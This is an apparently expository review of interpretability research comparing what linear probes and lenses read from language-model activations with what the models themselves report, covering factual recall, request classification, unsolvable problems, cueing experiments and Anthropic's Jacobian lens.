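One answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, because it depends on the wording of the question and on chance. The researchers instead scored many candidate answers to each question and counted how often a correct one beat an incorrect one:

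K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

K resembles AUC, but it compares answers only within a question. A probe could get a good AUC over a whole dataset by learning which questions are easy, but that wouldn't raise its K. K also counts a tie as a failure.

A model's K depends on the scorer. An external scorer uses only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens, while an internal scorer can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer has a higher average K than every external scorer, by a statistically significant margin.

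One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
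| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. If we rank the answers by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is correct gives a higher K, and the probe ranks every pair correctly. But the probe scores "Volvo" only just above "BMW Group", and all its scores are below 0.5, so it would have rejected all six answers if used as a yes-or-no classifier.

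### The 40% gap

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and had another model grade them. For an average of 64% of the questions, the dataset's answer was missing from the samples, so the researchers added it.

The researchers trained the probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions. They took 2,000 questions that each model normally answered correctly and sampled at a high temperature until the model also gave a wrong answer. If they had just labeled a model's ordinary answers right or wrong, the right ones would have come mostly from questions the model knew and the wrong ones from questions it didn't, so the probe might have learned to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. None of the test facts appeared in the training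 set.

The probe had a higher K than the best external scorer for all three models on all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%. With a gap of that size, if the best external scorer ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

Like AUC, K ignores thresholds, so a badly placed threshold can't produce this gap, but a poor prompt could. The definition requires the probe to beat every external scorer, and the full comparison had only three: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and a prompt asking whether the answer was correct. The prompt was always the best of these, but it contained no worked examples, while the probe had 2,000 labelled questions to learn from. The prompt also used the letters A and B as answer codes, a format that Villuri and colleagues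 found can reverse a small model's ranking.

So the activations contained information that these three scorers missed. The models may not have used this information, or the prompt may have failed to elicit what they could have reported. The researchers did not edit the activations to test whether the models used the information.

### Answers that never appear

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. In some of these cases, the model had given a correct answer in different words. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses", for example, but it did write "Volvo", which also counts as correct. The researchers therefore applied a stricter test, which required that the model had never written a correct answer in any wording and that it gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%. On average, 7.2%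 of the questions passed.

In a thousand samples, an answer that a model gives just 0.3% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The probe's training doesn't explain the result, because its correct examples were the answers the model was most likely to write. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked these unsampled ones near the bottom.

But all 1,000 samples came from the same prompt, without reasoning. Reasoning would probably recover some of the 7.2%, as it did other missed facts in the later *Thinking to Recall*.

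The hidden knowledge was also less useful than a 40% gap suggests. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing whichever of the 1,000 samples the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, so the probe often scored the right answer highest even when the model had not generated it.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar result in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. The probe picked the correct answer to some questions that the model consistently got wrong. Orgad and colleagues took this as a hint that the model knew the right answer but something else made it write a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe can also classify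 single answers correctly by detecting the model's uncertainty, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Gekhman and colleagues' measure is less open to this objection because the probe must rank competing answers to the same question.

### What kind of help a request needs

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) classifies requests that a user might make to an AI agent by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing such as arithmetic, and whether they change anything in the world. For example, asking for Cristiano Ronaldo's current club needs only outside information, while booking a flight needs outside information and also changes something.

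The researchers trained a probe for each of the three properties on 1,600 labelled requests, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. They also gave the model the definitions and four worked examples, and asked it to classify the requests itself. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 920 new requests:

| Property | Probe correct | Model's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3% | 78.8% |
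| Needs processing | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Changes something | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three together | 94.0% | 68.0% |

On 29.6% of the requests, the probe got all three properties right but the model's answer did not. The reverse happened on 3.6%. Three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed overall gaps of 25 to 38 percentage points.

Most of this gap has little to do with the model's internal states. Three classifiers that read only the text of the request scored between 83% and 86%, and one of them just counted words and word pairs. Learning from 1,600 labelled examples is therefore enough to beat Llama's own answers by up to 18 points, out of a total gap of 26.

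The labels also follow conventions that are hard to guess. "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. Information counts as available if the request contains it or the model retains it from training. Llama's answers were worst on this property. The three properties make eight possible combinations, so four worked examples can't illustrate them all.

The probes picked up more than the text-only classifiers. On 220 requests with misleading wording, Llama's probes got all three properties right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. One such request asked about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number of cables in stock. But the researchers asked the models for their own classifications only on the ordinary requests, not on the misleading ones.

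These results mostly support the explanation that the prompt failed to elicit the information. Choo and colleagues say that other prompts or training might close the gap, and that they have not tested whether the models use the information when choosing tools.

### Recognising an unsolvable problem and saying so

Suppose a licence plate must have two different letters, and the two letters must also be the same. No such plate exists, but Llama 3.1 8B did a calculation and answered that there are 1,170.

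Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for where such a model goes wrong. They used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. They trained two probes on the activations from seven models' written solutions. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable.

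Both probes worked. Across the models, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.87 for knowledge and 0.83 to 0.94 for verbalization. To see whether they had found the same thing, the researchers compared the directions of their weights:

cos(k, v) = k·v / (‖k‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between the two directions is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. It ranged from 0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.65 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the two directions overlap considerably. A value below 1 doesn't prove that the model represents two separate things, because two knowledge probes trained on different problems would not match perfectly either. To interpret the gap, we would need to know how closely two such probes agree.

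Xiros and colleagues also found that activations from made-up solutions and from refusals differed more along the verbalization direction than along the knowledge direction. They concluded that a model that invents a solution mainly goes wrong in what it says rather than in what it knows. This reasoning is close to circular, because they had trained the verbalization probe to tell those two kinds of response apart. The activations also came from the solutions themselves, so the probe could have detected what the model had already written.

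The licence plate example is weak for another reason. The researchers say the model internally recognised the contradiction, because the knowledge probe gave the problem a score of 0.72. If the score is in log-odds, it corresponds to a 67% chance that the problem is unsolvable. But 81% of the probe's training examples were unsolvable, so unless the researchers corrected for this imbalance, the probe rated this problem as less likely to be unsolvable than the average training example.

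Changing the prompt provides clearer evidence. The standard prompt only told the model to solve the problem. When the prompt also allowed the model to say that the problem was unsolvable, all seven models did so more often, and they still rarely rejected solvable problems. In these cases the standard prompt had failed to elicit the report, and a model that answered it with a number was hardly claiming that a solution existed.

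The researchers also steered the models by adding the probe directions to their activations during generation. With strong steering, Qwen3-4B rejected up to about 80% of the solvable problems, compared with 1% without steering. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe detected an unsolvable problem avoided most of these false alarms and still produced more correct refusals. This shows that the probe's information is good enough to trigger a refusal, but the researchers' rule, rather than the model, linked that information to refusing. Steering had no effect on refusals in Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B. In those two models, the information the probe found is best described as decodable but unused, at least along these directions.

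### When the model's answer beats the probe

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. No prompt mentioned the ban, so the model had to learn it from examples or rewards. After training, it avoided all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes, up from 4%.

Agarwal then trained probes to predict, before the model wrote anything, which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out.

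| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Usual rate for each ingredient, ignoring the dish | 77.4% |
| Best probe | 83.8% |
| Model's answer about what it would use | 87.8% |

The model's answer was better than every probe's. But this is an easy kind of report. Listing the ingredients it would use for a dish is much the same task as writing the recipe, and a model can get the list right without representing any rule.

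The trained models did badly when they had to name the banned ingredients. Asked what a traditional chef would use that they would avoid, the model trained on examples named an average of 0.16 of the five and the one trained with rewards named 0.07, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. Adding 20 training examples that spelled out the ban made no difference to this score. The reward had penalised the banned words in any context, and the trained models also became much worse at saying what a professional chef would use. Agarwal concludes that the training taught them to suppress certain words rather than to follow a rule about their own cooking.

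The probe results can't show whether the model represents the ban. A recipe may lack soy sauce because of the training or because it is for Scandinavian salmon, and the probe beat the usual rate by more than a point only for soy sauce and sugar, which depend heavily on the type of dish. The probed model also may not have learned the ban. Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes used to test the probes, which can't be true of a model that leaves out all five ingredients more than 90% of the time.

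The study still shows that probing a model does not always reveal more than asking it. For the ban itself, the most likely explanation is that the model has no usable representation of it as a rule.

### Larger and newer models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling and grading so many answers takes a lot of computation. Researchers studying larger models use other methods and generally find that the gap depends heavily on how they ask.

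*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) tested 18 open models of up to 34 billion parameters on figures from ten mythologies. On average, a probe identified a name's mythology 79% of the time. When asked to name, say, the Finnish sky god, the models were right only 26% of the time. They were right 67% of the time when given the equivalent figures from all ten mythologies to choose from.

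The researchers conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions but lose them while generating an answer. But the probe predicts the culture from a name, while the model has to produce the name when given the culture, which is a different test. Someone who knows that Thor is Norse can't necessarily name every Norse god. The answer key is also debatable, since it lists Thor as the Norse "supreme sky god" although the researchers note that Odin is the chief sky god. And a classifier given only the spelling of the names scored 60%.

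In five of the six Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models, the newest in the study, the multiple-choice answers outperformed the probe. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly 95% of the time, while its probe scored 69%. The results show no sign that a probe can find information in these models that a well-chosen question can't elicit.

The evidence for the leading commercial models comes from comparing different ways of asking them questions. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning mainly helped models recall facts they had already stored. It recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning models could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored, so the models were probably retrieving most of the recovered answers instead of working them out. Rare facts were especially hard to retrieve, even though most were stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts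 from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but could directly recall only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones. The researchers suggest that knowledge that looks hidden may be accessible only in the right context.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a much smaller change, starting a model's answer with the correct first token and letting the model continue. Across 16 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers to questions with multi-token answers. The share did not fall in the largest models. The first token gives away part of the answer, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the model had the fact. But the models could also answer most of these questions by reasoning, without the hint.

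### Why the results differ

The studies gave their probes and their models very different amounts of help.

| Study | What the probe had to predict | Labelled data | How the researchers asked the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct | 2,000 questions | One prompt to answer, one to check answers | Probe 40% better, in relative terms |
| Choo and colleagues | The researchers' categories | 1,600 requests | Definitions and four examples | Probe 26 points better (Llama) |
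| Xiros and colleagues | Whether a problem is solvable | About 1,400 problems | Several prompts, some with hints | No common score |
| Chelombitko and colleagues | Which mythology a name is from | 270 names | Choice of ten names | Probe 12 points better on average |
| Agarwal | What the model will leave out | 900 dishes | "What would you use?" | Probe 4 points worse |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. A probe only has to classify an answer it is given, while a model answering an open question has to find one name among thousands. Much of the gap on factual questions is therefore the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it. Giving the model a choice of answers removes this disadvantage, and in the newest models it also removed the probe's lead.

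The type of label also affects the comparison between the probe and the model. When labels follow the researchers' own conventions, as in the study by Choo and colleagues, the probe learns those conventions from its training data, while the model has to infer them from a short prompt. The model has the advantage when labels describe its own behaviour, as in Agarwal's study, because it can simply start doing the task.

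A fairer comparison would train the model to report on the same labelled examples used to train the probe, then test both on new ones. If the probe still did better, its training could not explain the gap. None of these studies made this comparison for the information its probe was reading.

None of these results is evidence that models deliberately withhold information, either, because the models had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The facts in *Inside-Out* that never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers are the best candidates for information that a model uses but can't report. To confirm this, researchers would have to ask the questions again with reasoning allowed and with answers to choose from, then test whether the model uses any of the facts it still fails to report.

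## Cueing a model after the fact

Sperling played his tone after the letters had disappeared, and the tone did not reveal what the letters were. An equivalent test for a model would let it process something, remove the original, and then ask about one randomly chosen part. Frontera Del Valle (2026) ran an experiment close to this in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*.

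### Four squares and a late question

Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images as well as text, processed a picture of four coloured squares on a grey field. After a short acknowledgement, Frontera Del Valle asked which of six colours had been at one location, such as the bottom centre, without showing the picture again. This is called the cached condition because the model answers from a cache of numbers it computed while processing the picture.

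The colour names came from the model itself. Frontera Del Valle showed it patches of many hues and kept only names that it used consistently, then tested it on other hues nearby. The results depended heavily on how the question described the six options:

| Options given as | Correct, cached condition |
|---|---|
| Colour words | 85.0% |
| Numbers, each standing for a colour word | 83.5% |
| Hue angles, each with its colour word | 80.1% |
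| Hue angles, with a key given once | 63.2% |
| Hue angles alone | 22.3% |

Random guessing would score 16.7%. The picture and the six colours were the same in every row, so someone who tested the model only with hue angles would have wrongly concluded that it retained almost nothing. Adding the colour words didn't teach the model to read the angles. When Frontera Del Valle put the wrong word beside each angle, the model followed the word 75% of the time and the angle 5%.

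A model could get some answers right by remembering which colours were in the picture but not where they were. To rule this out, Frontera Del Valle used pairs of pictures that were identical except that two squares had swapped colours, a check called the cue crossover. Suppose orange is on the left and blue on the right in one picture, and the reverse in the other. From the first picture to the second, the model's scores should shift from orange towards blue when the question is about the left square, and from blue towards orange when it is about the right. They shouldn't shift when the question is about a square that didn't change. The scores followed this pattern strongly with colour words and only weakly with hue angles.

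The answer format mattered just as much with photographs, this time with the image in the prompt. The same model had to choose which of nine positions an object occupied, where chance was 11.1%. It was right 68.5% of the time when the options were phrases such as "top-left" and 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 68.0% with phrases and 59.0% with pixel coordinates. Its developers had trained it on pixel coordinates, whereas Qwen3-VL learned coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

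The experiment leaves out the whole-report half of Sperling's design. Frontera Del Valle never asked the model to name all four colours at once, so the results can't show that a cue recovers more than a whole report would. With only four squares, the model might well have named them all.

### What a model keeps

In the cached condition, the picture is absent from the question but not from the model's memory. At every layer, a transformer turns each token's activation into two further lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the software stores them for as long as the conversation lasts. When a later token needs information, the model computes a query *q* from that token's activation and compares it with every stored key *k*:

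weight on token i = e^(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ/√d)

information fetched = Σᵢ (weight on token i × valueᵢ)

Here *d* is the length of a key. Suppose each square is one token, and a question about the bottom centre gives that square a score (q·k/√d) of 4 and each of the other three a score of 1. The bottom centre square then gets a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3e), or 87%, so most of the fetched information is about its colour.

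In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare the query to a retrieval cue, the keys to an index and the values to the stored content. To test this, they took pairs of prompts with different answers and replaced the values in one prompt with those from the other. The models then tended to answer as if they had received the prompt the values came from.

Unless the software discards or compresses the cache, the keys and values for a square are exactly the same a thousand tokens later. The cached condition differs little from an ordinary prompt, because a model always uses an image's stored keys and values to answer a question that comes after it. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 84.4% with the squares in the prompt and 85.0% in the cached condition. Sperling could measure how long the image lasted by delaying the tone, but delaying the question to a model only adds more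 text.

The timing of a question affects models, though sometimes in the opposite direction from people. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compared prompts with the question before the image to prompts with the question after it. Four of five models did better when the question came after. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 8.1 percentage points on one benchmark, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first. So a difference between early and late cues in a model need not be due to forgetting.

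Extra text can still make stored information harder to use. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the N-back task, in which a model reads a stream of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The models got worse as N grew, as people do, although every letter was still in the prompt. Most of their false matches were on lures, letters that matched the one N−1 or N+1 places earlier instead. With N at 2, the typical model called 79% of lures a match, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

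A probe on the activations nevertheless distinguished real matches from lures with an AUC of 1.00, while the models' own preference for answering "match" scored 0.63. Making the models' attention more precise hardly helped, but removing half of the information about which letters had appeared at the other positions improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The other letters were interfering with the decision, so when a cue fails in a model, the cause may be competition between items rather than decay.

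### Reports without a time limit

Sperling's participants had to report what they saw before the image faded. A language model's stored picture stays the same while it writes, so a fair whole report should let the model write as much as it needs to.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, provide a rough version of the missing comparison. They gave InternVL2-76B, a large image-reading model, a picture and the prompt "describe the image". They then asked yes-or-no questions about the picture, varying the information available for answering them. In one condition, GPT-4 answered from the written description alone. In others, InternVL2 answered from its stored activations for the words of the prompt, either alone or together with the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention.

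| Source of the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 84.8% |
| Stored prompt tokens and 5% of image tokens | 81.5% |
| The written description, read by GPT-4 | 73.2% |
| Stored prompt tokens alone | 61.0% |

A small part of the stored state supported more correct answers than the description did. This looks like Sperling's surplus, though the comparison exaggerates it. GPT-4 got only 36% of the questions about celebrities right, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Leaving those questions out roughly halves the gap. "Describe the image" is also a poor request for a full report, since most people wouldn't respond by listing every object and its colour. On questions about written text in the pictures, the description led to more correct answers than the whole image did (77.5% against 67.5%).

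### Revealed or created

Critics of Block's argument point out that a late cue might change what a person experiences instead of revealing it. These possibilities are easier to separate in a transformer, because each token can draw only on earlier ones, so a cue can't alter the activations that came before it. A researcher can save those activations and use them to study what the model had computed by the time the cue arrived.

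A cue can still start a new computation. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found signs that the meaning of a question reaches the last tokens of the prompt first, and that some attention heads then retrieve information from the image in response. The cue may reveal an answer the model had already worked out, or it may help create one that the model works out from the stored material only because of the question.

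Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found apparent examples of both. They trained probes on the activations at a word in a sentence with no question ("The word 'cat' appears in this sentence.") and at the end of a prompt with a question about the word. To count as successful, a probe had to beat a baseline that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length or which letters it contained.

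In all 16 models, the word's own activations encoded its last letter, and the probes beat the baseline by an average of 31 percentage points. The probes did no better than the baseline at reading the word's length from those activations. When the prompt asked for the length, however, they could read it from the activations at the end of the prompt, beating the baseline by 38 points. The models had already encoded the last letter before the question, but they seem to have worked out the length in response to it.

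Because the probes were linear, the question may only have made a stored length linearly readable. Acharya and colleagues do not rule this out, but their controls show that the question's content matters. For the last letter, about 70% of the question's effect depended on asking for the last letter, and only 8% came from asking a different question about the word's characters.

A more striking case of created content comes from conversation. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues had models choose a secret word, and a simulated player then guessed its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or another that fitted the clues. A model passed if it said yes only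 to the word it had revealed.

In Hangman, four models that saw only the public conversation passed in 2% to 12% of runs. In a similar game where the model played a patient with a secret illness, they passed in 2% to 26%. These reasoning models could have picked a word in their private reasoning, but the software discarded that reasoning after each turn, as chat products commonly do. When Baldelli and colleagues kept it, the pass rates in Hangman rose to between 82% and 98%.

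Unreliable yes-or-no answers can't be the main reason for the low scores in Hangman, because the same questions worked well there once the models could see their earlier reasoning. They could still have lowered some scores, since one model tended to deny every candidate. In most runs, the models probably hadn't settled on a word until the researchers asked for one. Someone who read only the first copy of the conversation would have thought that the question had revealed a word the model had already chosen.

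A cue can also supply part of the answer, as "porcupine" did in the experiments on masked words. Sok and colleagues faced this problem when they started models' answers with the correct first token, so they paired questions of the same type, such as two about cities, and tried each question with its own first token and with its partner's. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model gave them beforehand. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, where 50% would be chance. The models therefore often distinguished the right start from the wrong one, but much of the benefit of such a cue may still come from the hint.

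### A full cueing experiment

A test that avoids these problems would use properties that follow from a text but are not stated in it. Otherwise a model can answer a late question by copying. In a task from *Lost in the Middle* (2025), for example, a token after a list specifies how many of the last items to recall. The cue comes late, but the items are all in the list.

Consider short passages like this one: "Marta knocked the snow off her boots, waited 25 minutes for the bus and spent 40 minutes at the dentist." A reader can infer that it is winter and that the waiting and the appointment took more than an hour in total. The experiment would go as follows:

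1. Write 1,000 passages that each imply eight such properties. Each property has two possible values, and each value is right in half the passages, independently of the other properties.
2. End every passage with the same neutral sentence, such as "That is the end of the passage." Save the model's keys, values and activations at this point, and start every later test from a fresh copy.
3. In one copy, ask for a free report of everything that the model can infer, with no length limit. In another, ask about all eight properties at once.
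4. In further copies, ask about one property, chosen at random, and require an immediate one-word answer. Offer both values in a random order. Ask the same question without the passage to check that it doesn't give the answer away.
5. Repeat step 4 with the passage blocked, so that neither the question nor the answer can attend to its tokens. The model can still use the neutral sentence, which it processed before the question.
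6. Train a probe for each property on the activations at the neutral sentence, and test it on new passages. Compare it with a classifier that reads only the text.
7. As an uncued control, replace the question with an unrelated one of the same length, and check whether a probe can read the property at the end of the prompt. Do the same with the matching question.

The fresh copies matter because earlier questions can affect later answers. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) retested models on questions about an image that they had answered correctly when asked one at a time. The models got 14.4% of these questions wrong when other questions about the same image came first, and 28.3% wrong when the earlier questions were about a different image.

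Blocking attention is the most informative step and the easiest to misinterpret. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend" and asked for the friend's name. When they stopped the final position from attending to the name, the model almost always failed, although it could still attend to every other word. The words after the name had been able to attend to it but mostly had not stored it. Adding "a physicist" after the name sometimes let the model recover it, while "a human" or an incorrect description made little difference.

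A model that fails when the passage is blocked may still have inferred the property, because the inference may be stored at the passage's tokens and not copied to the neutral sentence. The researcher should run the probes on the passage's tokens as well. Blocking can also disrupt the model in other ways, so the experiment needs a few items in which the neutral sentence states the answer. If the model fails on those too, the procedure is at fault.

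### Reading the results

Here are invented results for two of the eight properties. Chance is 50% in every row except the free report.

| Test (invented numbers) | Season | Total over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Free report: right | 34% | 6% |
| Free report: wrong | 4% | 2% |
| All eight questions at once | 93% | 88% |
| One question | 94% | 90% |
| One question, without the passage | 50% | 50% |
| One question, passage blocked | 86% | 52% |
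| Probe before any question | 90% | 53% |
| Probe after an unrelated question | 89% | 54% |
| Probe after the matching question | 95% | 91% |

To compare the cued answers with the free report, we have to correct for guessing. With two equally likely values, someone who knows the answer in a share *s* of cases and guesses in the rest is right in s + (1 − s)/2 of them. This gives

s = 2 × accuracy − 1

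When asked a single question about the season, the model could therefore supply the answer in 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 88% of passages. The same formula gives 80% for the total time. In a free report, lucky guesses should be about as common as unlucky ones, so we subtract the wrong statements from the right ones, which leaves 30% for the season and 4% for the time.

| | Season | Total over an hour |
|---|---|---|
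| Known, from one question | 88% | 80% |
| Known, from the free report | 30% | 4% |
| Surplus | 58 points | 76 points |
| Known with the passage blocked | 72% | 4% |

The model had apparently not worked out the total time before it was asked. A probe could not read the total before the question or after an unrelated one, and the model could not answer once the passage was blocked, which favours created content. A probe could read the season before any question, and the model could usually report it without going back to the passage, which favours revealed content. Sperling's comparison alone would still show a larger surplus for the total time than for the season.

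The model might have stored only "snow" at the neutral sentence and inferred "winter" when it processed the question. To test this, the researcher could edit the model's activations at the neutral sentence, switching winter to summer along the probe's direction for season while changing the information about snow as little as possible. The researcher would then ask the question with the passage blocked, so that the model couldn't retrieve the snow from it again. If the answers changed from winter to summer, the model was using a stored representation of the season.

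Other results would be harder to interpret. If probes could read a property from the passage's tokens but the model failed with the passage blocked, the next step would be to repeat the swap at those tokens with the passage unblocked. If the model succeeded with the passage blocked but the probe failed, the property might be stored in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the model might be inferring it from a summary.

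Even in a clear case of revealed content, the model can report the information, since it reported the season as soon as someone asked. These numbers also don't show a limit like the one Sperling found. The model did almost as well with eight questions at once as with one, so its free report was short because the request was vague. A closer counterpart to overflow would be a model that gets 94% right on any single question but 60% on all eight together, even when it has room to write the answers out one by one. The answers would also have to be readable beforehand.

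None of the experiments described here combines all seven steps. Acharya and colleagues come closest to testing what existed before the cue, but they did not block access or change any activations. Kaduri and colleagues compared a free report with later questions and restricted what the model could use, but took no probe reading from before the questions. The full design requires only an open-weight model and standard tools. For properties that take real inference, it would show how much of a cued answer existed before the cue.

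## The part of a model's activity that is available for report

A model may fail to report something because it was asked the wrong question, and asking more questions can never completely rule that out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, starts with the model's activations instead of its answers. The researchers searched the activations for patterns that tend to make the model say particular words, whether or not it says them on a given occasion, and then tested what else those patterns do. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

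### The Jacobian lens

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, turns an activation from a middle layer into a ranked list of words.

1. Run the model on a text and record the activation *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in *h* would change each number in the final activation, both at the same position and at every later one. This table of slopes is a Jacobian.
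3. Average the tables over all these positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by the average table, then convert the result into word probabilities with the model's own unembedding matrix, W_U.

As formulas:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" is a rescaling that the model applies before its unembedding matrix.

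The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along a "spider" direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 1 in each of 100 texts. In one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "8" by 2, but it has no effect on "8" in the other 99. Averaged over the 100 texts, the push adds 1 to "spider" and only 0.02 to "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

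The logit lens skips the second and third steps, which makes it less reliable in earlier layers. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction, and tends to give the answer too early. On a question whose answer was "red" because it was about Mars, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, while the J-lens ranked "color", then "Mars", then "red". (Layer numbers in this study run from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

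The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model and simply predicts the next word in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers in between, from about 38 to 92, the workspace, after Dehaene and Naccache's theory.

### From the lens to the J-space

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so some combination of these directions can reproduce almost any activation exactly. The researchers therefore combine only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that these combinations can produce. An activation's J-space part is the closest match in that set, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

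For example, when a model reads about a spider, the J-space part of an activation might combine "spider", "web" and "insect". The remainder might record the part of speech and the position in the sentence.

### Report

In the simplest experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens list just before the model answered "Soccer". After the researchers replaced the Soccer direction with the Rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, similar swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

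To test whether another part of the activation would work just as well, the researchers represented each concept without using the J-lens. They took the activation just before the model responded to a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of the result typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance, but swapping that part put the new item in the top five 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so 5% of the time. Even that small effect disappeared when the researchers kept the relevant J-space values fixed, so later layers had probably been copying the concept into the J-space. The pattern was similar when the researchers injected concepts and asked the model to detect them.

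### Deliberate control

The model can also hold a concept in the J-space while writing about something else. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in the J-lens list partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. The model copied the sentence without mentioning either task.

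This is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it looks. The target almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it, but naming it without any instruction worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the target had about the same effect as just naming it. Better evidence is that the target appeared much less often when it was described as irrelevant to the task than when it was only named.

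In a further test, the model had to either name an implied concept or avoid it. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model was told to name either the country or a different one. Over 63 such items, removing the concept's J-lens direction in the early workspace layers hardly affected how well the model could name the concept, but when told to avoid it, the model failed about five times as often. Removing the direction in late layers made the model less likely to say the concept under either instruction. The model therefore seems to use the early representation to hold back an answer, which is more than preparing to say a word.

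### Silent reasoning

When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" there, the answer became "6". On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps changed the answer to match the new step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

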